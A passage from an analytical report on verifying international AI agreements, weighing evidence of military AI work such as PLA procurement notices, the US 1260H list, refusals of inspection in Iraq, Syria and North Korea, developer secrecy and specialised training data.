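Fusion also makes some ties harder to interpret. If the government tells universities to support the policy, a university president has a reason to praise it whatever the university's laboratories are doing. The president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University praised it in a 2022 speech. Cooperation agreements are also hard to interpret, because they may lead to a joint weapons project or to nothing.

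### What procurement notices reveal

McFaul and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in the PLA's published contract award notices. They used keyword searches and language models to find notices related to AI, checked a sample by hand, and ended up with 2,857 from January 2023 to December 2024. These named 1,560 winning organisations, and the team looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

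The team sorted the contractors into three groups: state-owned enterprises, which describe themselves as state property; research institutions, which are mostly universities; and the remaining companies, which it called nontraditional vendors. The values below cover only the contracts with a published price.

| Supplier | Organisations | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
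| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Nontraditional vendors are typically young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and most have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have promised to invest. Their average contract is worth about as much as five H100 chips. Such a contract can show that a firm does some military business, but it is too small to explain why a large data centre was built.

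The study also tests how well a university's reputation predicts whether it wins these contracts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work will help the armed forces. Of the 51 universities that won at least two of the contracts, the institute rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not rate the other eight. An analyst who investigated only the universities rated high or very high risk would have missed 22 of the 51. One of them, East China Normal University, was rated low risk but won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles map their surroundings. Some of these universities' military ties may be newer than the ratings, which date from 2019.

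McFaul and colleagues describe the limits of the figures. The data omit classified contracts and a set of notices from early 2023. "AI-related" covers logistics systems and virtual reality as well as drones. Ownership is self-reported, and the team thinks many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The sample is also unsuited to calculating a likelihood ratio because it consists entirely of organisations that sold to the PLA. To know how unusual such a sale is, an analyst would also need to count the Chinese AI companies and laboratories that have never made one.

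### How complete fusion is

McFaul and colleagues found that military-civil fusion in China is more limited than it is thought to be by some people, who take the phrase to mean that the army has anything a Chinese company has.

Private firms are clearly taking part. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. They won 61% of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, close to the 63% for state enterprises. That comparison is shaky because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so many losing bids are missing.

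State enterprises still received 63% of the money in the table, and eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state enterprises or research bodies with defence ties. The study concludes that private firms still face high barriers, that the state protects its own companies from competition, especially for major weapons, and that reforms have had mixed success. It cannot determine whether the policy brought in the new firms, because China's technology industry grew enormously in the same years and many of these firms might have sought military customers anyway. Beijing has also used the term less often in public, for unclear reasons.

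Because military-civil fusion in China is incomplete, an actual PLA contract still separates some AI companies from others, which makes it useful as evidence. If fusion were complete, every Chinese AI company would have ties to the PLA, and knowing about a particular company's ties would add nothing.

### Common ties and rare ties

Military ties become weaker evidence of a weapons programme as they become more common among civil programmes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of comparable programmes are weapons programmes. In a nuclear-like field, 90% of weapons programmes and 10% of civil ones have military ties. In an AI-like field, 95% of weapons programmes and 80% of civil ones do.

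| | Nuclear-like field | AI-like field |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes with ties | 90% | 95% |
| Civil programmes with ties | 10% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of a tie | 9 | 1.19 |
| Probability of a weapons programme, if ties exist | 32% | 6% |
| Probability of a weapons programme, if none exist | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Out of 10,000 programmes in the nuclear-like field, 450 weapons programmes and 950 civil ones have military ties, so about one in three of the programmes with ties is a weapons programme. In the AI-like field, an analyst would have to investigate 8,075 programmes with ties to find 475 weapons programmes. Weapons programmes are more likely to have ties in the AI-like field, but a tie is much weaker evidence there because so many civil programmes also have them.

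In the AI-like field (last row), finding no ties cuts the odds of a weapons programme to a quarter of their previous value, while finding ties raises them by less than a fifth. Finding no ties is therefore more informative than finding some, provided the analyst can be sure there are none.

Outsiders usually can't be sure whether an AI programme has military ties, because they see only the public ones. Suppose that half of the weapons programmes with ties hide them, but only a tenth of the civil programmes with ties do. Ties would then be visible in 47.5% of weapons programmes and 72% of civil ones. A public defence contract would lower the probability that a programme is for weapons from 5% to about 3%, and the lack of one would raise it to 9%. Nobody has measured how often AI programmes hide their military ties, so an analyst can't be certain whether a public contract makes a weapons programme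 more or less likely.

Military ties are evidence only about military use. A company with no military customers could exceed the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, while an army could stay well below it for years by using small, permitted models.

### The Section 1260H list

The United States formally lists companies based on affiliation. Section 1260H of its defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030 (Morrison Foerster, *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List*, 2026).

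The Pentagon's criteria for listing Chinese military companies are broad and don't require a link to any particular product or weapon. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that companies qualify through direct or indirect ties to the PLA, and that the Pentagon says those on the list contribute to military-civil fusion. Companies must also provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and must operate "directly or indirectly in the United States", according to the official notice quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Expands Chinese Military Company List* (2026).

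On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Next Web puts the new total at 188. The additions include Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models, and the robot maker Unitree. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* notes that the list now includes well-known companies that are not state-owned and that few people would think of as defence firms. China and several of the companies deny any military affiliation, according to The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026).

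Being listed has milder consequences than being on the Entity List, which restricts exports. Since 30 June 2026 the Department of Defense has generally been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects little immediate effect, given the kinds of company on the list. The lawyers Slaughter and Smith (2026) warn that government contractors face wider risks if they do business with a listed company or share a lobbying firm with one.

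Loose criteria are easier to defend when the penalty is mild. A buyer may reasonably avoid a supplier because of a doubtful military connection. A listed company that never wanted a Pentagon contract suffers little beyond damage to its reputation. The same connection would be a poor basis for accusing the company of breaking an agreement.

The Pentagon's handling of the list is a further reason for caution. On 13 February 2026 it added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the router maker TP-Link, then withdrew the list within minutes without explanation. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that analysts were unsure of the administration's intentions before President Trump's expected trip to China in April. The four companies were on the June list. Any evidence against them can hardly have changed within minutes, so whether a company is listed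 on a given day may depend on diplomacy as well as its conduct.

Absence from the list is not reassuring either, because the list excludes companies that do no business in the United States. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their sample were not under U.S. sanctions.

### Ties that narrow down the purpose

Some ties show much more clearly than others what the work is for, and a contract for a named weapon function is probably the clearest. The contract notices that McFaul and colleagues collected vary widely in how clearly they show this. iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system, which any large organisation might want. Tsinghua University won one for software that creates virtual targets for drones, which may help to test their targeting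 systems. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", a title that doesn't identify the algorithm's function.

Requests for proposals usually contain more detail, since an army has to tell suppliers what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests from the same two years. In them, the army sought AI for decision support, better sensors and combining data from many sources, among other uses. An analyst who can match a request to its award notice learns both the function and the supplier.

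Suppose a rule bans software that attacks targets without human approval, and analysts find a contract for such software in 30% of the programmes that break the rule and 1% of those that don't, some of which are only testing defences. Finding a contract then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises a 5% estimated probability of a violation to 61%. Failing to find one lowers the probability only to 3.6%, because most violators would not advertise such a contract.

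Classified work is harder to judge. It shows that the company works for the armed forces or intelligence services, which rules out a purely civilian business. But armies classify staff records, maintenance data and translations as well as weapons, and Claude's presence on classified American systems was compatible with any of these. The evidence is much more specific when the analyst also knows which unit set the task, because work for a missile brigade has fewer innocent explanations than work for a personnel office.

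Soldiers guarding the outside of a data centre may only show that the government considers the building worth protecting, as it would a power station. Officers inside who decide which jobs run on the chips would be a much stronger sign of military involvement, similar to the military administrators on the firewall's list. An inspector could check the cluster's scheduling records, which show who submitted each job and who can move it ahead of others. The company's accounts could also show whether one military customer pays for most of the computing time. If so, the site depends on that customer, however many small civilian clients it also serves.

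## Secrecy, classification and refusal to cooperate

Many of the checks described so far depend on asking the owner for a contract, a site visit or records of the jobs a cluster ran, and the owner can refuse. Carlson's fifth sign of weapons intent is poor cooperation with inspectors, which reflects the common intuition that someone with nothing to hide would cooperate. How often that is true depends on how much cooperating would harm an innocent owner.

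### Why refusal can be evidence

In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each worked out a version of this argument, asking what buyers should conclude when a seller who could prove the quality of its goods stays silent. The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose ten companies differ in how well they keep to an agreement, and each can prove its record at no cost. The company with the best record opens its books to distinguish itself from the others. The average record of the nine silent companies is now worse than the average of all ten, so the best of the nine gains by opening its books too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and outsiders can infer its poor record from its silence.

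Inferring a bad record from a company's silence works only if disclosure places little burden on the company, the company trusts the inspector, and it has nothing else worth hiding. Otherwise some companies with good records will also stay silent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of comparable programmes are prohibited and that 90% of those refuse an inspection. If only 2% of permitted programmes refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 45 and raises the probability that a programme is prohibited to 70%. If 60% of permitted programmes refuse, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 7%. An analyst therefore has to study how often permitted programmes refuse inspections.

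### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid as much as it could. In June its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to reach trucks carrying enrichment equipment. Iraq had declared nuclear work at only one site, Tuwaitha, but inspectors eventually found it at thirty. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) puts the secret programme at about 20,000 staff and $10 billion to $15 billion. Even at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA had been inspecting for years, its inspectors had never entered one whole research area. Iraq did not admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents until August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected.

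By then most of the banned weapons were gone. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present, and had kept few records. It had lied about having the weapons, and now it could not prove it had destroyed them. In early 2003 it dug up bombs and fragments where it said it had destroyed them, but it still could not account for everything.

Weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. Iraq let them into sites but did not answer many of their questions. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. The American government treated the unanswered questions as proof of hidden weapons and invaded in March.

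The Iraq Survey Group found in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from some old abandoned chemical shells. It concluded that Saddam wanted inspectors to believe the weapons were gone, so that the UN would lift its sanctions. But he also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s, to suspect that he still had them, and full disclosure would have removed that deterrent.

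Iraq also had little reason to trust the inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspection teams as cover to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam. His officials were hiding his security arrangements as well as weapons, and the two kinds of concealment looked alike from outside. In a 2006 review, the CIA admitted that its analysts had focused on finding weapons and thought too little about what else a frightened dictatorship would protect.

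Iraq's earlier lies were a good reason for suspicion. The mistake was to let those lies determine how all later evidence was interpreted, so that even when inspectors found nothing, this was taken as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons well. By Bayes' rule, if finding weapons would raise the probability of a secret programme, failing to find them must lower it, at least a little.

### Dair Alzour

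Syria's secrecy concealed a reactor. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Within seven weeks Syria had removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest. The IAEA received allegations that the building was a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria said the building was military and connected with missiles. It allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008, then refused to let them return or to show them three other places allegedly linked to the site. It argued that it owed the agency no more information because the sites were military. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement contained no such exemption, and it repeatedly offered arrangements to protect unrelated secrets.

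The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out the evidence it had anyway:

- The building's size and layout matched the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.
- The site's pumps could cool a reactor of that size, about 25 megawatts of heat.
- Syria said that the pumps served a civilian water-treatment plant 5 km away, but they had no connection to that plant until Syria laid one after the bombing.
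- Samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered improbable from the particles' shape and distribution.

The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In a footnote, it explained that absolute proof of a country's compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from everything it knows.

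Syria's refusal contributed little to that conclusion. At the three other sites, the IAEA had the allegations and the refusal but not much else, and it said it could not assess what the sites were for. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, said that Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate and had not, but that the IAEA had enough information to reach a conclusion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In a June 2011 resolution, also called *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency's Board of Governors similarly found Syria in breach for building a reactor without declaring it or supplying its design. The preamble describes the lack of cooperation as a matter of "serious concern".

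Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples taken from the related locations in 2024 contained man-made uranium particles. In July 2026 Syria told the IAEA about another undeclared site. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal there. They had to tear down walls to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* adds that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste.

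Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Syria had kept three related places closed, and the IAEA now linked one to making fuel and another to planned reprocessing, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). All three had also stored construction material or been connected with the site in some other way.

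*IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says the IAEA confirmed that the bombed site was a reactor under construction. A later Reuters story, published by the Jerusalem Post as *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*, still says "very likely". The IAEA listed the reactor among the facilities Syria should have declared. On 9 September, the board ended Syria's non-compliance without objection. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the reactor's design was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

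An analyst who relied only on refusal to cooperate would have been right about Syria and wrong about Iraq in 2003. One difference was that physical evidence contradicted the Syrian government's account, while inspectors in Iraq were visiting the suspected sites and finding very little.

Syria's change of government also shows how much the consequences of disclosure matter, because the new leaders could expose Assad's programme without taking the blame for it. Similarly, after its own change of government, Romania asked the IAEA in April 1992 to inspect laboratory research it had discovered from the former regime, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992).

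### What a refusal means in law

The IAEA's strongest formal tool is the special inspection, which it may request when the information a country provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. Before 1991 the IAEA had formally used special inspections only three times, always at places the country had declared, according to Rockwood and colleagues. In 1992 its board confirmed that they could take place anywhere in a country with a comprehensive agreement. By 2019 the IAEA had formally demanded one at an undeclared site only in North Korea. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the sequence:

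1. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign. Inspectors' samples of the plutonium and waste were inconsistent with that account.
2. The IAEA asked to see two places that it thought were connected with nuclear waste. North Korea refused because they were military sites and because the agency had used information from a third party.
3. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general formally requested access. On 25 February the board declared access "essential and urgent", a decision that obliges a country to comply even if it disputes the request.
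4. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The board also found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, defines diversion as use for a purpose that the agreement prohibits. The board had established that North Korea had broken its duty to admit inspectors and that nobody could rule out a bomb, but it did not find that North Korea was making one. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

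Rockwood and colleagues think the IAEA's reluctance to demand special inspections has weakened the tool. Wider access under the additional protocol partly makes up for this in the countries that have accepted it. The Washington Institute urged a special inspection in Syria, and noted that South Korea and Libya had made one unnecessary by giving the IAEA the access it asked for. Libya pursued a nuclear weapon until 2003, so cooperation doesn't prove that a country never sought one.

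The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter procedure, called a challenge inspection. Any member can request one if it suspects another of cheating. Inspectors can go in at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The country may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation another way. An innocent country therefore has much less reason to object.

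No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997, so analysts have no record of how innocent and guilty countries respond to one. A government that requests an inspection may expose its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country looks better than before.

A country can also stop inspections as a form of protest. In August 2022, Russia halted American inspections under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The United States accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Yet both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. Russia's refusal of inspections broke the treaty's rules, but it was poor evidence that Russia had exceeded the warhead limits.

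The drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide what a refusal to cooperate means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an agreement could either presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the main rule or make the refusal itself a violation. The second option seems better because it lets officials penalise the refusal without claiming to know the reason for it, just as the duty to declare nuclear plants lets them penalise a failure to declare one without claiming to know what it is for.

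### Why honest AI developers keep secrets

If the rival government asked for records of every job run in the past year on the company's 100,000 H100 chips, the company could have several ordinary reasons to refuse.

- **Trade secrets.** The records would show which training methods the company tried and which of them failed. A competitor could save a great deal of computing time by knowing that.
- **Theft.** A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training, so the company avoids showing strangers where they are or how it protects them.
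- **Customers' privacy.** Some jobs belong to clients such as banks and hospitals. Contracts and privacy law may forbid the company from revealing their data, and it may not know what those clients are computing.
- **Defence classification.** If the company does classified work, its staff could go to prison for describing it. The law may even forbid them to confirm that a contract exists, and in that case the refusal reflects the government's wishes more than the company's.

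Wasil and colleagues recount that American officials rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared it would expose companies' proprietary information. An analyst in a rival country could have taken the rejection as a sign of a secret weapons programme.

The threat of theft makes secrecy especially hard to interpret, because the security measures experts recommend look like concealment from outside. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, advised AI companies in 2024 to keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and watch for disloyal staff. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

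| What an outsider sees | The security reason | The suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no data leaves the training cluster | A thief cannot easily copy the weights out | The owner is hiding a training run |
| Only a few staff may enter or know the project | Spies have fewer people to bribe or threaten | It is a secret military project |
| The company does not publish the site's address | Saboteurs cannot find it | The site is undeclared |
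| The company investigates employees' backgrounds | Spies may apply for jobs | An intelligence service runs the site |

A company that followed this advice carefully and a company hiding a prohibited project would both show all four signs, so the likelihood ratio of each sign is probably close to 1. Good security could even be weak evidence of an honest owner if careful companies are also more likely to keep agreements, but nobody has measured that.

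An analyst can learn more by offering the company a way to answer without giving up the secret. An inspector might see each customer's total computing time under a code number, without the nature of the work, or examine the records in a locked room at the company's office. Suppose only 10% of permitted programmes would refuse such an offer, compared with 60% for the original request, while 90% of prohibited ones still would. The likelihood ratio of a refusal then rises from 1.5 to 9, and the probability that a programme that refuses is prohibited rises from 7% to 32%. This is why Syria's rejection of the IAEA's repeated offers was more suspicious than its claim to military secrecy alone.

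Technology might make such offers more credible. Baker and colleagues propose combining power meters with a small cluster that both sides trust, which would check whether the declared work accounts for the readings. The checks are meant to keep models, data and code confidential. But Baker and colleagues say these methods still face unsolved technical problems. Until someone solves them, a company can reasonably doubt a promise that its secrets are safe.

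### When better detection gives honest owners more to fear

Better monitoring does not necessarily make a refusal to cooperate stronger evidence of prohibited intent. Daley points out that software that detects a prohibited training run can also reveal information the inspector was never meant to learn. For example, a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory has kept within its limits may show how often it runs experiments, and records of when chips were out of service may show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. Even a narrow report could indicate when the next model is due if it is combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications.

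An inspector can also keep today's data and analyse it in five years with much better tools, so a cautious owner has to assume the worst about what the data might reveal.

Such fears drive the loop Daley describes, in which less data leads to more demands for access, and those demands lead to less data. Domestic opponents of the agreement then point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more intrusive inspection. Each step is reasonable to whoever takes it, and the loop can occur even if neither country is cheating. A refusal in the middle of it is therefore weak evidence of what is in the data centre.

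Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the inspected party check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see. Engineers would test beforehand how much the system reveals when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Some leakage would remain, because an agreement cannot stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from their own sources.

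If Daley is right, honest AI developers will become more secretive as monitoring improves, which would make secrecy a weaker sign of cheating. This effect might be small for a rule that inspectors can check by counting chips, because the count reveals little else. It would be larger for rules about purpose, where an inspector has to learn what the work is.

### Papers that stop appearing

A group of researchers going quiet is sometimes a sign of secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. The American and British journals had almost nothing on the subject, and the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet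 programme.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb when he noticed that fission papers had disappeared from foreign journals. American physicists had begun to withhold these papers voluntarily in 1940, and by 1942 the work was a secret government project. Flyorov's letter to Stalin was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British bomb effort.

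The silence was good evidence of government secrecy, because little else could explain why so many physicists stopped publishing on fission at about the same time. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and scientists had published around a hundred papers on it in 1939 alone. Academic physicists built their careers on publication, and no company was selling fission products that rivals might copy. But the secrecy showed only that governments considered the work important to the war. Flerov needed his own knowledge of physics to guess that they were working on a bomb.

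AI laboratories have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish work that might help rivals. Suppose 90% of prohibited programmes and 70% of permitted ones stop publishing their training methods. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so learning that a programme has stopped publishing raises a 5% probability that it is prohibited to just over 6%.

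A company's silence on a single subject might still be useful evidence. If it keeps publishing on most subjects but its papers on one military application all stop in the same month, competition is a less likely explanation, especially if the application has no civilian market. An analyst would want to compare the company with its rivals, since a whole industry may stop publishing on a subject once that subject becomes profitable. The researchers may also have changed jobs, or the conference that published their papers may have closed. A sudden gap is stronger evidence if the company had published on the subject regularly for a long time.

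Watching for laboratories that stop publishing will probably become less useful over time. The method doesn't work on a laboratory that never published, and a laboratory that knows analysts are watching can keep releasing harmless papers.

### False declarations

A false answer is usually stronger evidence of prohibited intent than a refusal to answer. A company with ordinary secrets can refuse to discuss its customers, and most people will understand. It has much less reason to invent customers, since inspectors who discover the lie will doubt everything else it has told them. False answers are therefore much rarer than refusals among companies doing permitted work.

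A specific claim is easier to check than a refusal to answer, because it can conflict with physical facts. Syria's refusal to discuss the bombed building gave the IAEA no claim to test. When Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a water-treatment plant, inspectors could look for a pipe connecting the two. Syria also said that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Even so, the IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use for the barite.

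A lie shows that the speaker is hiding something, but it may be something minor. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at a small Syrian research reactor, separate from Dair Alzour. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the IAEA's samples did not support this. Syria then admitted that it had prepared tens of grams of a uranium compound there without reporting it. Inspectors visited the plant that had supplied the uranium, found nothing inconsistent with the new account, and went back to routine checks. Syria's first explanation was untrue, but it hid a tiny amount compared with the 73 tonnes that inspectors found in 2026.

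Companies may misstate their computing capacity for reasons other than hiding prohibited AI work. A start-up may exaggerate the number of chips it owns to impress investors, and a company that bought smuggled chips may leave them out of its declaration even if it uses them for video games. Honest errors are also common. A clerk may count servers that have not arrived, or two subsidiaries may report the same building.

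The way a company corrects a wrong declaration can be more informative than the original error. An honest owner usually has documents that predate the inspectors' questions, such as delivery notes or a warehouse lease, which lead inspectors to things they did not know about. A dishonest one tends to admit only what inspectors have already found, as Syria did at first with its research reactor, and changes the story again when they find more. Inspectors can test for this by withholding some of what they know and comparing it with the corrected declaration.

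## Specialised data and the hiring of experts

An organisation that refuses every inspection of its AI facility still has to obtain data and hire experts, and both can leave traces elsewhere. These traces should be better evidence of purpose than chip purchases, because nearly all AI work needs chips but much less of it needs any particular kind of data or expert. A hospital group and a missile laboratory might each buy 1,000 H100s, but only the laboratory has a use for the radar signatures of foreign fighter jets. Many inputs are more ambiguous. For example, both navies and marine biologists record underwater sound.

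### What an outsider could see at each stage

To help exporters apply the control lists to AI, Brockmann of SIPRI suggests looking for indicators at each stage of a system's development. Classifying an export is a narrower problem than finding a secret programme, but both depend on how far someone has adapted a general technology to one use, which developers mostly do in the later stages.

| Stage | What an outsider might see | Value as evidence of purpose |
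|---|---|---|
| General training data | Mass copying of web pages, licences from publishers | Almost none |
| Specialised data | Purchases of unusual data, contracts for labelling it, sensor trials | High if the data has few civilian uses |
| Fine-tuning | Very little, unless an inspector can read the data | High for an inspector, low for anyone else |
| Testing | Work at test ranges, military exercises, published results | Moderate to high |
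| Deployment | Tenders, new equipment, trained units | High, but late |

Developers first train a large model on a broad collection of text, images or code, much of it from the internet. An army building its own language model would collect much the same material as a company building a chatbot.

The second stage is more revealing because someone has to prepare the data. Suppose two teams have the same million aerial photographs. One team labels each vehicle as a car, a bus or a lorry, which would suit a traffic planner. The other labels tanks, fuel trucks and mobile command posts. The labels show what each team wants its model to detect. Brockmann describes this as a "growing degree of intentionality" in the data. He adds that many arms producers label their own data or commission a data set, which makes the purpose easier to establish than if they had bought one off the shelf.

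Labelling also involves many people, though they may not know what they are working on. In 2019 the news site The Intercept reported that crowd workers had labelled objects in images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, without learning what the work was for.

Some rules have treated the type of data as a reason for closer attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have applied to drug companies as well as to anyone designing a pathogen, so crossing it was a reason to ask questions, not evidence of a bad purpose.

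Fine-tuning data is probably the most useful thing for an inspector to read. Hickey argues that it reveals more about a developer than the general training data, which is far larger and less specific. In his example, a military takes a model that can already recognise objects and fine-tunes it on satellite and sensor data to detect an adversary's missile movements. But the data may fit on one disk, and an outsider has little chance of seeing it.

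Hickey notes that developers often test civilian models openly, whereas military tests are usually covert. Even so, tests that involve equipment are easier to observe, because a drone firing at a target on a test range is visible to satellites and a chatbot test is not. By the time a system is deployed, an army's tenders may have made its purpose public. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, for example, reports Chinese requests for drone swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them.

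More general models may weaken the signs at every stage. Hickey contrasts them with the American Aegis missile defence system, which can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles. A more general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile might also predict that of a long-range one, so deploying it would be less reassuring.

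A good enough general model may not need specialised training. South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* describes a December 2023 paper in which researchers at a PLA university connected a military AI system to two commercial Chinese models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. They gave Ernie information about the weapons and deployments in a simulation of the 2011 American intervention in Libya, and reported that it predicted the next American move. Because all the military content was in the prompts, analysts looking for a military training set would have found none.

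### Reading other countries' scientific papers

Outsiders rarely see the data, but they can often see who publishes on a subject. The IAEA uses publications in its search for undeclared nuclear work. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes case studies in which IAEA staff used link analysis, a method that maps connections between people, organisations and subjects. They ran it on the agency's own bibliography of nuclear literature, two large databases of journal articles, and patents from around the world.

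Analysts first extract each paper's author, title and affiliation. Software then finds clusters of links, such as a group of chemists who regularly publish with a laboratory abroad. Finally, specialists discard what is irrelevant and study the remaining clusters themselves, as the IAEA analyst Regine Schuler explained at a 2015 meeting reported by Tabirian (2015) in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*.

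Scientific papers and patents show analysts what technology a country has, who collaborates with whom, and what the country may be able to do next. Analysts can compare this with the government's declarations. If a university publishes experiments on a type of uranium processing that its government has not declared, the IAEA can ask why. Patents may give an earlier warning, because inventors often file them before publishing. This method can't detect work that nobody writes up, and a published paper is stronger evidence of knowledge than of intent.

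The IAEA's 2011 annex on Iran contains three examples of differing strength. One is a set of papers on the behaviour of neutrons by researchers at two Iranian universities, Shahid Behesti and Amir Kabir. Neutron calculations help in designing a bomb, but reactor physicists do them all the time, so the papers were weak evidence.

Two other Iranian researchers presented work in 2005 on a narrower subject, exploding bridgewire detonators, which can fire several charges almost simultaneously. They were affiliated with Malek Ashtar University, which the IAEA connected to defence research, and with an air-defence manufacturer. The IAEA thought that such detonators had few uses outside nuclear weapons and that Iran had not explained its need for them. In its 2015 assessment, however, the agency acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of these detonators was growing, and such growth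 can make a technology a weaker indicator of nuclear weapons work.

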